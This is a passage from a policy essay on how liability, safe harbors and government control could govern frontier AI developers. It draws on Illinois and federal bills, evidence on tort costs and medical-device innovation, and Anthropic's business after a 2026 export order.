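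**The RISE Act.** Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the federal bill in June 2025. It covers the use of AI by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Suppose a doctor relies on a model that recommends the wrong dose, and the patient is injured. If the developer had published the required documents and kept them up to date, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The patient could therefore still sue someone with training and usually insurance, but this could be unfair to a doctor who had no way of spotting the error. The bill would not affect cases like Raine, in which a teenager used ChatGPT on his own.

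The Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Families could sue for ordinary negligence after a disaster that killed 99 people and did less damage than that, but not after one that killed 100. The protection would apply even if the model helped someone create a biological or nuclear weapon.

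According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a company could also satisfy the bill by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Both involve more supervision than publishing a plan, but the company could choose the easiest option. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill has no way to enforce the published plan.

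OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when a model kills or injures a child or causes the child severe emotional distress. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies are typically liable for harm from highly dangerous activities even if they were not at fault. SB 3444 would therefore make it harder to sue over an AI catastrophe than over an explosion at a fireworks warehouse.

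Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the audit law, which both companies supported. The House passed it 110–0, and Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that the governor signed it in July. The law gives developers no immunity, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so victims gain no new right to sue. Lawmakers moved its effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to Schweikert (2026) in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

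### Small harms or large ones

Ball suggests a possible limit on his plan that would work the opposite way from SB 3444. Developers would get full protection only for harm below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, they would get either no protection or only a presumption of reasonable care.

Suppose criminals use a certified model to cause $300 million in damage. Under Ball's limited version, the victims could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence, but they could under SB 3444. If the damage were $2 billion, they could sue under Ball's version but not under SB 3444.

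Neither arrangement is ideal. Ball's limit would remove lawsuits over harms a company can afford to pay for, which is where they deter best. SB 3444 would instead grant immunity for catastrophes. Ball argues in his Hyperdimensional essay that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent these, and if he is right, the public would give up little deterrence. But the public should get strong supervision in return, and SB 3444 offers only a published plan.

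### The case for one standard

Supporters of a safe harbor, or legal protection for companies that meet set conditions, want experts to decide in advance how much safety is enough. A certified developer would know what it had to do before releasing a model. Without a safe harbor, a developer has to guess what a jury will think years later, and juries can award very different sums for similar injuries. Ball worries that one bad ruling could delay American AI development for months while Chinese companies continue.

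Ball also points to the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford or even find liability insurance. Developers of open-weight models could be especially vulnerable to lawsuits. A developer can always monitor a closed model more closely than an open one, so Ball fears that a jury would find almost any open release careless. A court could avoid that result by counting the benefits of openness, as the Hand formula allows, but developers could not be sure that a court would do so.

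Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Ball reports that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches them, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The federal program for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85%.

That comparison supports a compensation program rather than immunity alone. When Congress limited suits against vaccine makers in 1986, it also created a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. None of the four AI proposals includes such a fund. A victim could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. One reader of Ball's Hyperdimensional essay objected that its suggestion to settle risks by contract did not address injured bystanders, who have no contract with the developer. Ball's later plan has the same problem, because a hospital that loses its records to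 a hacker never agreed to accept the risk.

### The incentive to do more than the standard requires

Critics also argue that a company with immunity has no reason to be safer than its certificate requires. Suppose a certified developer could add a safeguard that costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million a year in harm from misuse. (The numbers are invented.)

| Legal rule | What the safeguard saves the developer | Does it add the safeguard? |
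|---|---|---|
| Victims always recover their losses | $20 million | Yes |
| Full safe harbor | Nothing | No |
| Presumption of care, which victims overcome in 1 case in 10 | $2 million | No |
| Presumption of care, which victims overcome in 1 case in 2 | $10 million | Yes |

If victims overcome the presumption in one case in four, the developer breaks even. A bill like SB 813 could therefore preserve much of the incentive or almost none of it, depending on how much evidence courts demand from victims.

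Supporters can answer that the private body could add the safeguard to its standard after the next yearly audit, but the developer will often learn about the safeguard first and have little reason to volunteer for the extra cost. Ball's exception for gross negligence would help in extreme cases, such as when a company ignored a cheap fix for a known danger. This exception makes his shield narrower than the gunmakers' in one respect, since Congress rejected a similar one for them.

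Lawmakers could preserve more of the incentive by borrowing from the contractor defense and limiting the safe harbor to decisions that the certifying body had specifically reviewed. If the body approved a developer's method for blocking questions about viruses, a victim could not sue over that method, but the developer could still be sued over how the model behaves after hours of conversation with a suicidal user if the body had never considered it. Developers would have a reason to show auditors more of their work, though they would lose some of the certainty that makes a safe harbor attractive.

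Congress has tried a broader version for products that help prevent terrorism. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate a product such as a bomb detector. If the department certifies it, courts presume after a terrorist attack that the contractor defense applies, even if the buyer was a private business. The company must carry insurance, and its liability is capped at the amount of coverage. A similar law for AI would leave victims some insurance money to claim.

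### What a developer would gain and lose as a defense contractor

A frontier developer could gain protection when the military dictates how a model should behave. Suppose the Pentagon orders a version of Claude for armed drones and specifies that it must not refuse to identify targets. Anthropic warns that the model sometimes mistakes civilians or friendly soldiers for enemies, then delivers it as specified. If a drone then kills American soldiers because the model did not refuse, Anthropic would have a strong defense against a suit by their families. Amodei's warnings that Claude is not reliable enough to kill without human control would help the company meet the third condition.

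The defense would cover much less of what developers do now. A Pentagon office that buys the same model as everyone else is buying a stock product. Even for a custom model, the government can specify test scores and permitted uses, but nobody can write precise specifications for billions of model weights. If the drone failed because of a flaw in Anthropic's ordinary training, a court might treat it like the air conditioner case. After *Hencely*, a company that ran the model for the military and ignored instructions to monitor it would probably have no defense either.

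Contractor status would also not protect a developer from most lawsuits. For example, it would not affect the lawsuits families are bringing over ChatGPT, because the government did not design the chatbot their children used.

In return for this limited protection, the developer would give up some control over safety. If it added a safeguard that the specifications ruled out, the product would no longer conform, and the company could lose its defense in a suit over that safeguard. It could warn the Pentagon that an order was dangerous, but to keep the protection it would have to build what the Pentagon wanted. For a company like Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on military use, losing that control could be worse than risking a lawsuit.

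Congress could give contractors more protection from lawsuits, as it did for companies that helped test atomic weapons. People exposed to radiation in the tests had to sue the federal government instead of the contractors. Courts rejected many of their claims because the government is immune from suits over policy decisions. Congress set up a program to compensate them in 1990, decades after most of the tests.

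## Effects on innovation, competition and political power

Arms makers, drug companies and manufacturers have worked under strict supervision or the threat of lawsuits for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects on new products and competition. The business data for AI cover only a few months of 2026, so most claims about long-term effects are still predictions.

### From 51 defense contractors to 5

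During the 1990s the number of American aerospace and defense prime contractors, which sell major systems directly to the Pentagon, fell from 51 to 5. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of American companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3 between 1990 and 2020. For surface ships it fell from 8 to 2, and for tracked combat vehicles from 3 to 1.

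The department names budget cuts, cheap borrowing and the long gaps between major programs as the main causes, and does not list regulation among them. Mergers and acquisitions averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military spending was falling, but $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the September 11 attacks. A company that loses a competition may also leave the market because it can't afford to keep its designers and factories ready until the next one. Officials also encouraged the mergers. Dubach describes a 1993 Pentagon dinner, later nicknamed the Last Supper, at which the defense secretary and his deputy told executives that most of their companies would not survive the cuts.

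Regulation may still have contributed to consolidation. The department did not estimate the effect of security rules or export licenses, but it recommends lowering barriers to entry, which suggests its procedures keep some suppliers out. It reports that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and higher prices for weapons programs, though it worries that consolidation weakens the incentive to innovate.

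The main cause of the consolidation does not apply well to AI. The Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapon, so a budget cut can leave its maker without a buyer. Frontier developers have millions of other customers. Dubach predicts that defense money will reshape them anyway and describes classified work as a one-way ratchet, but by the essay's own figures, the government's share of Palantir's revenue fell from 58.2% in 2021 to 53.7% in fiscal year 2025 as its commercial sales grew.

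Supervision is more likely to reduce competition in AI through fixed costs. Suppose secure sites, vetting and audits cost every developer a hypothetical $100 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $500 million. Even if revenue thresholds exempted small companies, a growing company would find it harder to join the five or so leading developers.

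Military funding can also increase private research. Dubach cites a 2025 study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, who found that a 10% increase in government-funded defense research leads to a 5 to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry. The study examined funding rather than supervision, and secrecy could keep some defense research findings out of civilian products.

### Late and expensive weapons

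GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, with a total expected cost of more than $2.4 trillion. The average major program is now expected to take just over 12 years from its start to deliver a first usable version. Of the 72 major programs with cost data, 46 reported cost increases totaling $122 billion, and 16 reported decreases totaling $47 billion.

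GAO attributes many of the delays to immature technology and to requirements that officials set years before the system is built. Software has been a particular weakness. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025.

These figures come from cases where the government specifies and buys the product. They are a reason to worry if the Pentagon starts dictating how companies design frontier models, but they are weak evidence about rules for guarding a model that a company designs for its own customers. They also lack a comparison group, since there is no private market for nuclear submarines. Still, at the current pace, AI companies would release about 48 generations of models in 12 years, so the usual way of buying ships and aircraft would not work for AI.

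### New medicines after 1962

Approval rules have a more direct effect on new products. In 1962 Congress began requiring drugmakers to prove that a medicine works, not just that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. Some of that decline may have had other causes, because companies also introduced fewer new drugs in Britain, which had looser rules.

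The size of this effect probably does not carry over to AI. Drugmakers must run clinical trials that take years, whereas the American proposals for AI would typically add a month or two. But even a short review could discourage investment, because there is no agreed test for loss of control.

### Liability and research spending

Product liability could slow innovation, because it makes new products more expensive to sell, or encourage it, because it gives companies a reason to invent safer ones.

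Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s that had different liability costs. At the average level of these costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%. At very high levels, liability reduced research. The increase was greater for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with courts' growing attention to defective designs.

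A comparison between companies at one time cannot prove that liability caused the extra research, because inventive companies may have both bigger research budgets and higher insurance bills. But later work on changes in the law supports the same conclusion. In 2017 the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. One explanation is that doctors who worry about lawsuits want devices that prevent injuries.

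The 15% figure is a poor guide to how much a frontier developer would spend, because its research budget is already huge compared with a typical manufacturer's. The reversal at high liability costs matters more. Moderate liability might lead AI companies to do more safety research, but extreme liability might lead them to abandon useful products. Nobody has measured the level of liability at which the effect would reverse for AI.

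### The companies that stopped supplying implant makers

Galasso and Luo later found a case in which liability clearly reduced innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Suits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers, and many stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

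Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to isolate the effect on products that had not failed. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. The suppliers patented as many new polymers as before, because implants were a small part of their business. Galasso and Luo published the final version in 2022 with the same main conclusions.

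In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or producing. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not subtract any benefit from avoiding unsafe ones.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones. Suppose a start-up uses Claude to build an app that diagnoses skin cancer, the app misses tumors, and the start-up goes bankrupt. Its patients would then have a reason to sue Anthropic. If Anthropic earned little from medical start-ups, it might refuse to serve them, including those that test carefully and make good products.

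The comparison is imperfect because DuPont sold a raw material and told implant makers it was not responsible for testing their products, whereas an AI developer can monitor how customers use its model. An exemption as broad as the 1998 law's would therefore protect companies that could often have prevented the harm. A narrower one could protect a developer that disclosed its model's known weaknesses and had no part in designing the customer's product.

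### Device makers during and after lawsuits

Suits against device makers themselves had a milder effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants in 37 large groups of lawsuits, totaling more than 215,000 cases.

During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, a defendant introduced about 40% fewer new products in the disputed category. A company that normally launched five products a year would launch three, or 14 fewer over seven years. Launches recovered soon after the litigation ended. The study found no decline in patenting or in other product categories, and devices introduced after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe reported problems.

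In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state product liability law against devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Lawsuits over those devices declined, and the slowdown that usually came with litigation did not occur. This gives some support to protecting AI developers from lawsuits in exchange for supervision, but the FDA's review is much stricter than the certification in most of the AI proposals.

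A seven-year slowdown would be far more serious in AI, where products change every few months. A device maker can also keep launching heart valves while it defends its hip implants in court, but a frontier developer uses the same model for almost everything it sells. So far, the suicide suits have not visibly slowed OpenAI, which has released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since the Raine family sued, though nobody can know what it would have released without the suits.

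### R Street's case against litigation

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that lawsuits would be a bad way to govern AI. Several companies may train, modify and sell the same system, so none of them can know in advance which one a court will hold responsible. R Street expects companies to design products mainly to avoid lawsuits, which it thinks large companies could afford but small ones could not. It also argues that rulings would arrive years after the technology had changed, and that secret settlements would hide what went wrong.

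R Street accepts liability when a defective system causes a tangible injury, but it opposes broad new duties of care such as those it sees in the AI LEAD Act. It prefers disclosure that increases with risk, supervised trials of new products, standards written by industry, and quick ways to settle ordinary disputes outside court. Its main example of success is the internet, which grew rapidly under the protection of Section 230. American internet companies also had a large home market and plenty of investors, so the example suggests that legal protection helped but cannot show how much.

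Lawsuits delayed new medical devices, which supports part of R Street's argument. But R Street also claims that the tort system fails to make products safer, and Galasso and Luo found that it did make devices safer.

### How much of the money reaches victims

R Street writes that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in the tort system goes to lawyers and overhead. *Tort Costs in America* (McKnight and Hinton, 2022) puts the share much lower, at 47 cents. It estimates that the system cost $443 billion in 2020, of which $236 billion compensated people who brought claims. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, published the study, so the $236 billion is unlikely to be an overestimate.

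The average doesn't show the large differences between kinds of cases. The table combines McKnight and Hinton's figures with those from *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005).

| Where each dollar goes | Claimants | Their lawyers | Defense | Insurers' costs and profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tort claims, 2020 | 53 cents | 15 cents | 11 cents | 21 cents |
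| Car accidents, 2020 | 55 cents | 6 cents | 5 cents | 34 cents |
| Medical liability, 2020 | 27 cents | 34 cents | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Asbestos, through 2002 | 42 cents | 27 cents | 31 cents | Not listed separately |

McKnight and Hinton assumed, based on an earlier study, that bringing a claim costs a third more than defending it. They did not measure what claimants pay their lawyers, so their figures show rough proportions.

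R Street's figure fits medical liability but not the tort system as a whole. AI cases may resemble medical or asbestos cases more than car accidents, because both sides will need experts to argue about causation. Victims would then receive a smaller share of what companies pay, which is a serious drawback for them. That would not by itself make lawsuits a weak deterrent, because a company that pays a dollar has the same reason to avoid the next lawsuit whether the victim receives 27 cents of it or 55.

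R Street also overstates the growth of tort costs, saying they rose nearly twice as fast as the economy between 2016 and 2022. According to CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims, the study series behind such figures shows tort costs growing by 7.1% a year and the economy by 5.4%, so tort costs grew about a third faster.

R Street's concern for small companies has better support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tort Costs for Small Businesses* (2023) reports that businesses with yearly revenue of $10 million or less earn 20% of commercial revenue but bear 48% of commercial tort costs. These figures cover all kinds of businesses and claims, including delivery-van crashes, so the ratio for AI start-ups could be quite different.

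### Anthropic's business after the June order

The June 2026 export order gave investors and customers a direct test of how much a government-ordered shutdown hurts a frontier developer. The table compares a projection reported at the time in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* with the results in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| | Second quarter, projected | Second quarter, actual | Third quarter, actual |
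|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $559 million profit | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic therefore beat the projection in the quarter that included the shutdown. But the order affected only two models, both three days old, and customers could still use the others. Revenue grew another 47% in the third quarter, far less than the 145% that Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives for the second. The order may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may price competition. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

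Investors continued to back Anthropic after the government's order. Inc. Russia reports that the company had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion shortly before the order. Yeni Şafak puts its value at $2 trillion in mid-August and roughly $1.5 trillion when the prospectus for its stock offering appeared. By September 30, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. These figures rule out a collapse in investment, but they don't show whether investors would have paid more had the government not intervened.

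Customers' choices did change over the same months. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled 13% of its text traffic in April and more than half in August. This fits the prediction that a shutdown would push users toward models that no government can switch off. But cheap new Chinese models arrived in the same period, and Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the money customers spent on the platform. A better test of the prediction would be whether foreign customers switched faster than American ones, since they had more reason to fear another order.

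Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that more orders like the June one could follow and could damage its reputation whatever their outcome. Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that the June order had already driven customers away.

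A longer or broader order could do much more damage. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. If that share held in the third quarter, those models earned about $147 million a day. An 18-day order against all of them would put up to $2.7 billion at risk, though the loss would be smaller if customers switched to Anthropic's older models.

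### Who gains power

Each approach also shifts power over AI to different people.

| Approach | Who gains power | Feared abuse | Who warns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-style control | The president and security officials | Early access for allies, punishment for critics | Ball, the Center for American Progress |
| Weak control | A few chief executives | Private decisions on matters that voters should settle | Smith, Thompson |
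| Litigation | Judges, juries and plaintiffs' lawyers | National policy made through individual disputes | R Street Institute |

The evidence of abuse is strongest for government control. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the D.C. Circuit rejected similar constitutional arguments over the second designation. An Economist editorial that Mint republished says the administration has made up rules "on the fly", but notes that limits on OpenAI's model eased fears that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. It also warns that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access to them would gain great power. A columnist in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, thinks the June order may have been meant to coerce Anthropic, but takes China's reported plans to restrict exports of its own best models as a sign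 that the security fears may be genuine.

Competition currently limits the power of AI executives, which Smith and Thompson fear. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking each other and that none has led the market for long. Customers who dislike one company's terms can therefore switch to another. But the companies are not fully independent, since Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. If one developer pulled far ahead, customers would lose much of their bargaining power, and the government might too.

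R Street quotes the legal scholar George Priest, who called America's civil courts "the most powerful regulatory institution of the modern state". Plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they have reason to choose cases with large damages and sympathetic victims. Many small harms, such as minor losses from a faulty shopping agent, may never reach a court. But the courts' power is spread among many judges, who usually explain their rulings in public and answer to appeals courts. Congress can also change the law, as it did for gunmakers and for suppliers of implant materials. A secret order from one official has none of these checks unless a statute adds them.

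### Limits on each kind of power

Most critics of government control want to restrict it, not abolish it. The Economist proposes that elected leaders decide how much risk to accept and that technical experts test individual models. It suggests industry bodies under government oversight, like those in finance and electric power. This would make it harder for a president to bargain with each company over each release. But an industry body with only about five leading members could write rules that suit them and burden newcomers, so smaller companies and independent researchers would need seats on it.

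Published criteria, such as Mayer Brown's technical thresholds for export rules, would help a company show that officials had treated it differently from a competitor with a similar model. The White House has not published its review framework, so companies cannot use it for this purpose.

The Center for American Progress relies mainly on judicial review to protect against abuse, but ordinary lawsuits are slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for a ruling against the first Pentagon designation, and the June order ended after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. The quick court review that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires for film censorship would suit emergency orders better, and the judge could examine classified evidence in private.

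Time limits on suspensions need to match the speed of the industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension renewed once would keep a model off the market for 135 days, about three-quarters of the six months in which Anthropic's models are newest and earn most of its revenue. Even a temporary suspension could therefore destroy most of a model's commercial value. Congress could require stronger evidence for each renewal, so officials could act quickly on incomplete information but not keep relying on it.

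Congress could also separate the government's roles as customer and regulator, which the Pentagon combined in its dispute with Anthropic. An agency that wants better terms from a supplier should not also decide whether that supplier is dangerous. The NSA has a similar conflict of interest, because it reportedly uses Mythos for cyberattacks and its director decides which models the government should review.

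Limits on executives could include the surveillance law that Thompson wants. Outside audits and whistleblower protections would make it harder for a company to hide dangerous work, and antitrust enforcement could stop the leading developers from buying their rivals. In lawsuits, R Street wants courts to enforce clear standards instead of inventing their own. Such standards would make verdicts more predictable, but they would also shift power from juries to whoever wrote them, and large developers can afford more lobbyists to influence the drafting than victims can.
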